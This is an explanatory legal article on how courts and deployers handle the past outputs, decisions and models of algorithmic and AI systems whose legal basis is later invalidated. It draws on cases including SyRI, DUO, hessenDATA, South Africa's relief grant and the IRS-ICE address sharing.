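# When the legal basis for an AI system is struck down after its outputs have been used

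## What it means for an AI system to lose its legal basis

An AI system has a legal basis when a statute, a person's consent, an official's authority or some other ground makes it lawful to collect the system's data, run it and act on its output. Invalidation is a court's ruling that this basis was absent, unlawful or void, and it tends to come late. SyRI, a Dutch system that pooled agencies' data to identify likely welfare fraud, had a basis in legislation from 2014, but a Dutch court later found that it violated the European Convention on Human Rights, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*. By the time of such a ruling, officials may have cut payments because of a score, prosecutors may have charged people, and engineers may have trained a newer model on the results. The ruling that the basis was defective does not settle what should happen to those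 payment cuts, charges and models.

### The chain from data to further use

Suppose a welfare agency wants to find people who claim a single parent's benefit while living with a partner. One statute lets the agency obtain phone records (who called whom, when and from where), and another lets it obtain tax records. The agency's engineers use both, along with the results of 200,000 old investigations, to train a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The model gives every new claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and caseworkers investigate claims that score above 80. Some of those claimants lose the benefit and receive a demand to repay it. Prosecutors charge a few of them with fraud. The agency keeps the results to train next year's model and lends a copy of the current one to the housing department.

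The steps are collection, training, output, decision and further use, and each may need its own legal basis. The telecoms company needs a ground for handing over the records, and the agency needs one for running the model. The caseworker's power to stop a payment probably comes from ordinary benefits law, which may predate the software by decades. So a defect at one step does not automatically carry over to the next. If a court strikes down the phone-records statute, the caseworker can still lawfully stop paying someone who does not qualify, but the agency has lost one of its reasons for thinking that the person does not qualify. Every score that the model gave while its basis was invalid is an affected output. A decision that used such a score is much more likely to survive if the file also holds an independent ground for it, such as a tax return that puts the partner at the same address.

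The law often treats a machine that decides differently from one that recommends. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes how Britain makes this distinction. Since 5 February 2026, people who face a significant decision based solely on automated processing of personal data have had rights to information, to make representations, to human intervention and to contest the result. These particular safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome, but the public authority remains responsible for the decision. In Austria, a similar distinction determined whether a system could be used. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the data protection authority banned the employment service's jobseeker-profiling algorithm in 2020, and that a court overturned the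 ban in September 2025 because advisers kept real power to override the assessments. The imaginary agency's model only flags claims, so it would probably count as a recommender, provided the caseworkers do more than accept its flags.

### Three kinds of failure, and plain error

Now suppose the agency loses in court. A good deal depends on what exactly it got wrong.

A public body may have lacked authority to run the system or to act on its output. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 permits computers to make benefit decisions but presumes that humans are responsible for their operation. Counsel's *Good decision making* points out that full automation with little oversight may be an unlawful delegation of authority or an unlawful fettering of discretion (roughly, officials restricting their own judgment in advance). Australia's Robodebt scheme, which estimated welfare debts automatically by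 matching data, failed because officials lacked the power to act on its output. Justice Jennifer Davies of the Federal Court held that an automatic estimate gave officials no proper basis for concluding that the person owed the sum demanded, according to iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective algorithm*. A lack of authority can affect every case the system handled, including those where the answer was right, though an official who has the power can sometimes reconsider a case and reach the same result.

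The agency may instead have had the right to run a fraud model but not to use some of the data. A French case from 2019 is close to that of the invented agency, though it involved no machine learning. A family benefits office in Isère used a statutory power to obtain records from a husband's bank, concluded that his wife, who claimed as a single parent, had resumed married life, and asked for roughly €14,000 back. She challenged the statute, which also gave welfare inspectors access to phone and internet connection data. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2019-789 QPC du 14 juin 2019* (2019) explains that France's constitutional court accepted access to bank records because income and family situation bear directly on entitlement. The court rejected access to connection data, which give a precise and intrusive picture of someone's life and have no direct link to entitlement.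 One article of the social security code covered both, so the court struck down the whole article. It also barred anyone from using the ruling to contest earlier measures, so the woman gained no new ground for challenging her debt.

The same ruling would remove the invented agency's legal basis for using the phone records but not the tax records. A caseworker can remove a phone log from a paper file in a minute, but removing its influence from a model trained on it takes much more work.

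An AI system's decision rule can be unlawful even when its authority and data are both in order. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gave risk points to students who received the grant for living away from home, based on their age, type of education and distance from their parents. Staff then chose whom to visit from the resulting list. *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Education, reports that auditors at Algorithm Audit found the automated step marked students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then picked them for a home visit six times as often. The government accepted that this was unjustified indirect discrimination. In October 2024 a court in Overijssel excluded the home-visit evidence against one student and annulled the decision because nothing else supported it.

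A rule can be unlawful without discriminating against anyone. Privacy International describes a British benefits programme that could not assign two salary payments received in one month to different assessment periods. The court held that the department's failure to fix this was irrational and did not accept the cost of the fix as a justification. The natural remedy here is to correct the rule and recalculate with the same data.

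The difference between bad data and bad use already matters in American enforcement. In *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), a Jotwell review of two law articles, Margot Kaminski reports Christina Lee's argument that algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete a model, is two remedies that work the same way, one for unlawful training data and one that resembles a product recall.

A lawful system can also produce wrong results. In February 2024, near London Bridge, live facial recognition matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist image of his brother. Police stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and a campaigner challenged the police policy in the High Court, arguing that it left officers too much discretion, and lost (*Thompson and Carlo v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, 2026). The judges considered only the revised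 policy of September 2024, so the case does not establish that the stop was lawful. It does illustrate that proving a false match does not prove that the system's legal basis is invalid.

A technical error can also be a legal one. Gules-Guctas, of Ohio State University, analysed 71 American court dockets on algorithms in disability, unemployment and nutrition assistance, and traced the wrong outcomes to flawed data, poor design choices and built-in limits that arose when statutes were translated into code. Where a statute fixes what a person should receive, a miscalculation is a legal error. This reasoning fits the invented agency less well, because no statute fixes the right fraud score. Huq offers another basis for finding a legal error, arguing that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable.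 A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, but an agency that never tested its model might still fail that standard.

### Void, voidable and final

Once a court has found a defect, lawyers ask whether the act was void or voidable. A void act never had legal force, while a voidable act counts as valid until a court sets it aside, which the court may decline to do. In American law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2018), courts reviewing a voidable agency decision often ask whether the defect caused actual prejudice, and may uphold the decision if the error was harmless. Courts also have several ways of deciding whether a ruling applies retroactively or prospectively. A retroactive ruling treats the legal basis as invalid from the start, which exposes past acts to challenge. A prospective ruling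 changes the law only from its own date or a later one.

The argument for treating an unlawful regulation as void, rather than voidable, concerns who has to go to court. *In Defence of Classical Administrative Law* (Elliott, 2025) summarises a defence of this view that Elliott wrote with Philip Murray. If the regulation is void, a claimant whom the agency prosecutes under it can raise that as a defence without first getting another court to quash it. If it is merely voidable, people must obey it unless they have the means, opportunity and legal standing to get it quashed. Elliott points to a 2010 case in which the UK Supreme Court had found an asset-freezing measure unlawful and the Treasury asked for a few weeks' delay before the quashing took effect. The court refused because quashing only made plain that the measure had no legal effect, and a delay would have suggested otherwise.

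Eleven years later, in *R (Majera) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the UK Supreme Court was more doubtful. Lord Reed called it an over-simplification to say that an unlawful act has had no legal effect. If nobody challenges the act, it stays in effect. Even after a successful challenge, treating the act as if it had never existed may cause administrative chaos or expose innocent people who relied on it. He gave the example of police officers who had lawfully arrested people under byelaws that later turned out to be invalid. These remarks carry less weight because the court did not need them to decide the case, which concerned a judge's bail order. A court order, however defective, binds everyone it addresses until a court sets it aside. Elliott thinks the doubts are incompatible with the rule of law.

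In *The legal effect of unlawful administrative acts*, Forsyth calls such acts "theoretically void yet functionally voidable", which seems to fit the invented agency. Its regulation may never have been law, but its repayment demands will keep having consequences until someone acts to stop them.

A person may be too late to challenge a decision or conviction after the rule behind it is struck down. Once it is final, meaning that nobody can still appeal it in the ordinary way, it can remain in force without that rule. In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that the Department of Veterans Affairs did not have to reopen final benefits decisions after misinterpreting the law, as Government Executive's *Agency Doesn't Have to Reconsider Benefits Decisions After Misinterpreting the Law* (2022) reports. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that reliance on a plainly invalid regulation should not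 shield a final decision from review.

A court can declare that a statute or decision was invalid, whereas a regulator orders an organisation to do something or stop doing it. *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists the options: a fine, a temporary limit on processing, erasure of part of a dataset or, where proportionate, erasure of the model itself. None of these annuls a benefit decision or a conviction. The organisation can also contest the order in court. The Austrian ban was overturned after about five years, and if the employment service had destroyed its algorithm in the first month, it would have had no algorithm to resume using.

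### Legality against finality

Suppose the agency has sent 10,000 repayment demands, and 7,000 of the recipients really were living with a partner. If a court undoes everything, those 7,000 people keep money they were not entitled to, and the housing department, which did nothing wrong, has to revisit its own decisions. Courts may also have to overturn correct verdicts. If the court leaves everything alone, 3,000 people go on paying debts they never owed, and the agency keeps what it gained from records it had no right to see. Other agencies then learn that they can benefit from collecting records unlawfully as long as litigation is slow. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted, Lord Slynn worried about the consequences of undoing everything: "The unscrambling may produce more serious difficulties than the invalidity."

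The French and Dutch cases both concerned checks on benefit fraud, but they had opposite outcomes. The Conseil constitutionnel protected past measures from challenge because reopening them would have undermined the fight against welfare fraud, with "manifestly excessive" consequences. The Dutch minister decided to reverse every fine and recovery that DUO had imposed through its risk selection between 2012 and June 2023, including those in closed cases, for an expected 10,000 students and at a cost of more than €47 million. The Dutch Ministry of Education conceded that students who had deliberately abused the grant would also get money back, which it called socially undesirable. But the evidence was tainted in the same way in every case, no other evidence existed, and it was too late to gather any. The government has since set aside a further €80 million for compensation of up to €2,000 per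 student, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

Whether a correct finding should stand ought to depend partly on why the legal basis failed. A student whom DUO singled out unlawfully has a complaint even if the inspectors found an empty bedroom, because others who broke the same rule were much less likely to be visited. The case for permanently overturning a correct finding seems weaker when the only defect is that the wrong official signed the letter.

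### How far the cases reach machine learning

Most of the decided cases concern simple algorithms or data-collection laws. DUO's formula had three inputs, and the French case involved no algorithm. In a lecture on administrative law, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, distinguishes AI from simpler algorithms, using "AI" only for computer activity that is self-directed and self-adaptive.

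The law on powers and judicial review should apply to AI systems without much trouble, because it concerns the decision and how the authority reached it. One answer in *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026), a comparative exercise about a woman denied a payment by an algorithm, is that relying on an algorithm's output does not protect a decision from review, whether the algorithm is deterministic or learned.

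The analogy with simple algorithms is harder to apply to remedies. A clerk can remove one factor from a points formula and add up the rest. In the fraud model, phone records and tax records shaped the same parameters, so the direct way to learn what a claimant would have scored without the phone records is to train another model. It is also less clear whose rights are at stake. When courts exclude evidence, the person objecting is usually the one whose home or records the state searched. But the model can use patterns from other people's phone records to score a claimant whose own records the agency never held. The simple-algorithm cases do not establish whether that claimant can object.

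The EDPB has gone furthest on this question, in an opinion that guides regulators but lacks the force of a judgment. It says regulators should assess case by case how unlawful training affects later use, with one exception. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the earlier unlawfulness should not affect the lawfulness of later processing under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Under this exception, the agency might keep scoring new claimants with a model built from records it should never have had, although a regulator could still act over the original collection.

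## Reading the ruling: what falls, from what date and for whom

When a judgment goes against the invented agency, its lawyers should read the order before the reasons. The order is the passage in which the court quashes, declares or forbids something, and it is often much narrower than the criticism in the reasons. The lawyers need to know which link of the chain the order affects, from what date, for which people, and whether an appeal has put it on hold. If they misread it, the agency may keep running a system it has no right to run, or cancel thousands of decisions that the court left alone.

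### Which link the court struck

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, the Dutch system for finding likely welfare fraud. It declared that the statutory section authorising SyRI, and the chapter of regulations under it, had no binding force because they violated the right to private life. The main problem was that the state would not disclose its risk models, so neither the people whose data was in the files nor the judges could check how the system selected people. But the court accepted that a government may link files and use algorithms against fraud, and it did not decide whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It made no order about the risk reports SyRI had already produced. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system.

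*Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided that August, was a narrower win. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had twice been near the force's live facial recognition cameras in Cardiff. The court agreed that police policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. It also faulted the force's data protection assessment and its failure to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It rejected his argument that the interference with his privacy was disproportionate. The court declared that the force's use of the cameras on those two days, and its continuing use of them, had been unlawful. It quashed nothing and made no order about earlier matches, stops or arrests. A police force could fix the main defect by writing a tighter policy, and the Metropolitan Police's revised policy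 later survived the challenge that Shaun Thompson helped to bring.

A court can also strike down the legal basis for one use of a system and leave another in place. In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought software from Palantir that searches across police databases, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A 2018 state law let police use it to avert a danger or as a precaution against serious crime. Police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them as a precaution, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023). The court found the precautionary power unconstitutional because it allowed far-reaching analysis without an identifiable danger. The complaint against the other power was inadmissible, so the remaining 2,000 uses a year could continue with the same software.

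The German judges assessed what the law permitted, regardless of how the police used it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the wording was broad enough to allow self-learning systems and predictions about how dangerous a person is. The technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available, but this did not help the states. A deployer can therefore lose its legal basis even if its own model is simple, because the statute would have allowed a more intrusive one.

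### From what date

Under the ordinary English rule, a quashed act counts as void, so its consequences must be "unwound", according to JUSTICE's *JR and Courts Bill Briefing HoC Committee Stage Part 1 Judicial Review* (2021). A judgment held by The National Archives applies the rule to criminal convictions. A person had convictions for breaching an exclusion order that the Home Secretary had agreed should be quashed with effect from the date it was made. The appeal judges said they had no choice but to quash the convictions, and the sentence and financial orders fell too. However, the Home Secretary's concession depended on the person bringing an appeal.

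In German law, too, an unconstitutional law is normally void. If its sudden loss would do too much harm, however, the Federal Constitutional Court can declare it incompatible with the constitution but leave it in force for a time. The court left Hesse's law in force on certain conditions until new legislation replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes endangering life, limb or the state would follow. They had to explain this in writing in each case, and they could not use information from phone surveillance, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive sources. The court declared Hamburg's nearly identical law void at once.

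The court treated the two laws differently because Hamburg's police had never used their power and showed no sign of intending to, so voiding the law disrupted nothing. Hesse's police used theirs thousands of times a year. Letting them keep it temporarily is an understandable way to avoid disruption, but it gives an authority a better chance of keeping an unconstitutional power a little longer if it relies on that power heavily. The court did count it in Hesse's favour that its police had not used the power to its full extent.

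The German order does not address leads or profiles that hessenDATA had already produced, so general law applies to them. In Germany, the statute governing the constitutional court permits a retrial where a final conviction rests on an unconstitutional law. It leaves other final decisions in place but bars their enforcement from then on. If a hessenDATA search started an investigation that led to a burglary conviction, the conviction still rests on the criminal code, so the retrial rule probably does not apply.

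Since July 2022, when Parliament added section 29A to the *Senior Courts Act 1981*, courts in England have been able to remove or limit a quashing order's retrospective effect. They can also suspend the order until a set date, which the Supreme Court had refused to do in the asset-freezing case of 2010. The judge must consider, among other things, the nature of the defect, any harm to good administration, and the interests of both the people who relied on the challenged act and those who would benefit from its quashing.

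These two powers are easy to confuse. An order without retrospective effect permanently protects earlier acts by treating them as if they had always been valid, whereas a suspended order protects them only until the suspension ends. Under subsection (6), the quashing then takes effect from the beginning and covers the suspension period too. Suppose a judge quashes the invented agency's regulation but suspends the quashing for three months to give the agency time to make the change. If the agency scores another 50,000 claims in those months, it may have to reconsider those as well. Unless the order also limits its retrospective effect, the agency should use the time to stop relying on the system.

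Courts have hardly used either power. Kohli and Calzavara (2026), in *Remedies in Judicial Review*, knew of one civil case, a 2023 challenge by the charity ECPAT UK to Kent County Council. The council had stopped accepting some of the unaccompanied asylum-seeking children it was legally bound to look after, and had agreed a protocol that capped the numbers. Mr Justice Chamberlain quashed the protocol but suspended the quashing for three weeks to allow an orderly transition. He also listed a further hearing to check compliance, which English courts rarely do because they generally trust public bodies to obey. Since this order was suspended, not purely prospective, it seems that no court has yet made a purely prospective quashing order in a civil case, including one about an algorithm.

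American federal courts also apply rulings retroactively, but mainly to cases that are still open. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), retired federal employees wanted refunds of a state tax because the Supreme Court had struck down a similar one in 1989. The Court held that the 1989 ruling covered earlier tax years. Once the Supreme Court has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule to every case still open on direct review, even if the facts predate the ruling. An American version of the invented agency would have to apply such a ruling to claimants whose appeals are pending. Someone whose time to appeal ran out last year would usually get nothing, as in the veterans' benefits case of 2022.

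When the defect lies in a federal agency's own regulation, the usual remedy is vacatur, which sets the regulation aside. The alternative is remand without vacatur, in which the court sends the regulation back to the agency for repair but leaves it in force meanwhile. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., chooses between them by considering how serious the defect is and how disruptive vacatur would be, a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). In July 2008 it vacated an air-pollution rule, but that December it switched to remand without vacatur, leaving the rule in place until the agency could replace it, because a flawed rule protected the environment better than none.

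A deployer of an AI system has some control over how disruptive removing the system would be. If the hypothetical agency has dismissed the staff who used to choose cases by hand, it can truthfully tell the court that switching off the model would stop fraud checks. Judges should be wary of this argument when the agency created the dependence itself, especially if it did so after the lawsuit began.

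Some courts have less choice over the date from which a ruling takes effect. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to let national courts limit the effects of its data-retention rulings in time, and under Portugal's constitution, final convictions normally stand when a law is struck down.

### For whom

If 40 claimants sue and win, whether the agency must also change how it treats everyone else depends on the country and the type of order. A German statute makes the Federal Constitutional Court's decisions binding on every court and public authority, and their reasoning influences many bodies that were not parties to the case. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that on the day of the hessenDATA judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own planned police system that would take account of the ruling. In DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei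 automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), Germany's data protection authorities also treated the judgment as guidance for official use of automated data analysis generally.

The United States has moved the other way. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about an executive order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. An injunction may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The majority did not decide whether the executive order was lawful, or whether a court that vacates a regulation does so for everyone. It also left class actions available. A deployer therefore has to check which kind of relief the plaintiffs won. If 40 people won an ordinary injunction, the agency may be free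 to keep scoring everyone else, although others can sue on the same ground.

The majority recognised that giving plaintiffs complete relief sometimes helps people who did not sue. In its example, a court that orders a neighbour to turn down loud music for one plaintiff gives the whole street some peace. How this applies to machine learning is untested, but it could matter a good deal. If the plaintiffs object to receiving fraud scores, the agency can leave their 40 names off the list. If they object that their phone records helped to train the model, leaving them off the list does not remove what the model learned from those records. They could fairly argue that only withdrawing or retraining the model would give them complete relief, and that would benefit everyone else too.

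In England, a claimant can prove that the agency broke the law and still get no remedy. Kohli and Calzavara point to a provision under which the High Court must refuse relief if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. A claimant whose tax return shows a partner at the same address might lose on this ground while another claimant against the same system wins, so an agency should not read one such refusal as approval of its system.

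### A ruling under appeal: South Africa's relief grant

For the past 22 months the South African government has been running a benefits system under a judgment that a higher court may reverse. It introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for working-age adults who could not support themselves. The grant was R350 a month and is now R370, or about $23. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, calls the result the country's first large-scale, fully digital grant programme of its kind.

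The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) ran two automated checks on applicants. It searched government databases covering tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and home affairs for signs of other support. It also had applicants' banks report their deposits for that month. If the deposits exceeded the income threshold, which has been R624 since August 2022, SASSA refused the grant. If the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed. The checks as described don't require machine learning, so the case is relevant to AI mainly as an example of automated refusal on a very large scale.

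Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, according to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The checks explain only part of the fall, because the same regulations lowered the income threshold and the number of applications also halved. But the checks were plainly unreliable. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. The claimants, a think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, relied on a 2021 report suggesting that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including money that someone was holding for a relative.

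Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the claimants in January 2025. He found that the government persisted with the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, and he declared the regulations behind both checks invalid. He limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments. He also allowed people to apply at SASSA's offices and to submit new evidence when they appeal a refusal, and he gave the government four months to plan increases in the grant and the threshold.

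Twala's order does not mention the people whom SASSA had already refused, possibly because the claimants had not asked for those refusals to be reopened. The order also does not set a date from which the invalidity runs. South Africa's constitution allows a court to limit the retrospective effect of a declaration of invalidity, but Twala did not do so. If the order survives, someone refused in 2023 could argue that the check had no valid basis then either, but would probably have to bring a challenge to get any money.

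The government had asked for about two years to put things right, but Twala refused, finding this far too long for "those who do not know where their next meal will come from". In March 2025, the High Court of South Africa gave the government permission to appeal against the whole judgment. Under section 18(1) of the *Superior Courts Act, 2013* (Acts Online, 2013), an appeal suspends the order unless a court finds exceptional circumstances. The Constitutional Court has since reaffirmed this rule in a case about procurement regulations, Mondaq reports. Unless a court has made an exception for the grant, the government has already had nearly all of the time it asked for.

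When the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Counsel for the agency said about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that old data could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have it corrected. In the High Court, the government had conceded that this appeal process was too narrow because it did not admit new evidence. The Treasury estimated that what the claimants wanted would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and threshold rise. The claimants' counsel replied that their clients sought increases closer to inflation, and that the orders on in-person applications covered only new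 applicants.

By 25 November the judges had not ruled. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that about 8 million people receive the grant, that the government has extended it to March 2028, and that the policy meant to replace it is on hold. The Treasury insisted on waiting because a defeat in court could force the department to revise the new policy too.

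Waiting is lawful if the appeal suspends the order, but the amount SASSA may owe grows every month. An eligible person shut out by the checks since the January 2025 ruling has missed 22 payments, or R8,140 at the current rate. SASSA could limit the damage by recording which check caused each refusal and what the data showed. The records would tell it whom to look for if it loses, and would help it find people wrongly excluded by outdated databases even if it wins.

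### What a deployer must reopen

The table assumes that no later statute has reversed the ruling and that the ordinary time limits for appeals apply.

| Type of order | What the deployer must reopen |
|---|---|
| Legal basis void from the start | Open cases that depended on the struck link; final decisions only where local law allows |
| Law incompatible but temporarily in force | Uses after the ruling that broke the court's conditions; general law governs earlier ones |
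| Suspended quashing order | Nothing until the date set; then past cases, including those from the suspension period |
| Prospective-only quashing order | No earlier decisions on this ground |
| American ruling on federal law | Cases still open on direct review, even if the facts are old |
| Vacatur | Open cases that depended on the regulation; its reach beyond the parties is disputed |
| Remand without vacatur | Nothing yet; the regulation stays in force during repair |
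| Injunction limited to the parties | The plaintiffs' cases, as far as the injunction requires |
| Declaration only | Nothing automatically; affected people may rely on it in their own claims |
| Order suspended by an appeal | Nothing yet; possibly everything above if the appeal fails |

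## The first weeks: what to stop, what to seal and what to keep

Months can pass between a ruling that a system is unlawful and a final order about its outputs. Suppose a court has held that the invented agency had no right to the phone records, and no appeal has suspended the ruling. Nobody knows yet whether the agency will have to repay claimants, retrain the model or destroy it. In the first weeks, it needs to prevent further harm without ruling out any of those remedies.

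### Halting the system

The agency should first turn the model off for new claims and send those claims to caseworkers, so that people still get paid. This won't stop every use of the model. An overnight job may be sending scores to prosecutors, the housing department has its own copy, and the results of old investigations are going into next year's training data. Repayment demands that caseworkers approved last week may be waiting in a print queue. Someone has to find each of these and stop it separately.

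The existing scores need to be kept intact but sealed, so that only a few named people who need them for legal claims can view or use them. The seal has to cover screens and case notes as well as the main database, because a caseworker who can see that a claimant scored 93 will find the number hard to ignore.

The agency should also tell everyone who received scores which records the ruling affects, and ask who opened them and what they did next. It should tell prosecutors early, because a defendant may be about to plead guilty. The agency's own caseworkers should answer the same questions straight away, because a caseworker who can probably explain in the second week why she stopped a payment will be guessing three years later. If the agency kept a log linking data to models, outputs and decisions (a lineage record), much of this will take hours instead of months.

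The agency should keep the scores, even though it should never have produced them. A claimant may need her score to prove that it led to the investigation, and if the agency has deleted it, the agency benefits from its own breach. Under the GDPR, someone whose data an organisation has processed unlawfully can ask it to restrict the data instead of erasing it. The organisation may then store the data, but can otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. In American courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for failing to do so.

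### When a court forbids deletion

A judge can also order an organisation to keep data that it promised to delete. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete and keep them separate, including any that privacy laws might require it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its commitments to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The company stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it.

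In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's obligation to preserve newly deleted chats from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts that the news organisations had identified.

The case concerns evidence rather than invalidation, because no court had found that OpenAI held the chats unlawfully. But it does show how keeping everything can harm people outside a case. The order protected the news organisations' case by preserving the chats of a very large number of users who were not parties to it and thought their chats were gone. A deployer that has lost its legal basis could face a regulator who wants the data erased and a judge who wants it kept. It should take the conflict to the judge before deleting anything.

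### The tax addresses sent to immigration officers

American law has kept tax information confidential since 1976, with narrow exceptions. One lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give some information to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to use this exception to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people in the country unlawfully. Ten days later it dropped its stated policy of refusing requests for an address alone (Talwani, 2026, *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*). In June ICE asked for the addresses of 7.6 million people, then of about 7.3 million. The IRS refused both requests but accepted a third, for 1.28 million.

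Since staff could hardly check that many requests by hand, the IRS wrote a matching script that, as far as the court records show, involved no machine learning. Where ICE supplied a taxpayer number, the script released the person's last known address if the name and number matched. The law also required ICE to supply an address, but the script only checked the address field for a five- or nine-digit number that might be a ZIP code. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for the tax agency, found that the script accepted nonexistent codes such as 00000 and sometimes treated a five-digit house number as a ZIP code. Where there was no taxpayer number, the script could miss a true match because one record had "AVENUE" and the other "AVE". On 7 August 2025 the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses.

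That November, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly barred the IRS from sending more tax information to the immigration authorities under this exception unless it complied strictly with the law. She also required the IRS to tell the court before making further disclosures, according to TaxProf Blog's *ICE and the IRS* (2025). The addresses ICE already held were harder to control because ICE was not a party to the case, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) notes. So the judge had the Treasury notify ICE that it must restrict access to eligible investigators and, once it had finished with the data, return it or make it undisclosable.

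Another 11 weeks passed before a court bound ICE directly. Talwani, a federal judge in Massachusetts, was hearing a separate case in which ICE was a defendant. ICE told her that its cyber division had compared the addresses with its own list, found about 33,000 that were more recent, and made the data available to another team. The data had not entered ICE's main databases. It was on one employee's work computer, and nobody else had access at the time. The judge found that even the comparison was probably unlawful, because the people who did it were not investigating anyone. On 5 February 2026 she barred ICE and its parent department, Homeland Security, from "inspecting, viewing, using, copying, distributing, relying on, or otherwise acting upon" the data.

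She did not order ICE to delete it, but she required ICE to give a copy of the ruling to the employee whose computer held the file and to confirm by 10 February that it had done so. The government filed a compliance notice that day, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent*. Other deployers should also give the ruling to the person who can open the file and confirm delivery, because an order addressed to a department may take weeks to reach that person.

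The IRS and the judge counted the affected records differently. After the watchdog raised concerns, the IRS reviewed the records and estimated that ICE had supplied an incomplete or insufficient address in fewer than 5% of cases, or fewer than 2,400 people. FedScoop's *IRS official says agency improperly shared some taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the Treasury asked Homeland Security to prevent the spread of those records and "ensure appropriate disposal" of them. On 26 February, Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the tax code about 42,695 times, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*. That is the number of people whom the script had matched by taxpayer number without comparing addresses, while the IRS's estimate included only visibly bad entries.

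If ICE had sealed only the records that the IRS considered faulty, it could have kept using some 40,000 others that the judge considered unlawful. It is safer to seal the whole batch and sort it later. Disposing of the faulty records would also have been premature, because the IRS's admission concerned those records and the challengers had responded to it by asking to reopen the gathering of evidence.

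### Two appeals that seem to conflict

Two days before Kollar-Kotelly gave her count, the government won a related case, in which other groups had challenged the agreement between the two agencies. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, thought the challengers were unlikely to succeed. It held that the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request, and that the agreement was a nonbinding policy statement, which courts could not review under the statute the challengers relied on.

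Officials could have misread this decision as permission to open the file. The court had considered only the agreement as written, and said that how the IRS had applied it was not before the court. The script departed from the agreement's terms. On 8 September 2026 the same appeals court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's injunction. It found that the procedure probably broke the law because it did not require ICE to supply a real address or limit disclosure to people working on the criminal case, according to Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", as quoted in Raymond's *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026). The two decisions are consistent,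 because a lawful agreement does not give a legal basis to software that ignores its conditions.

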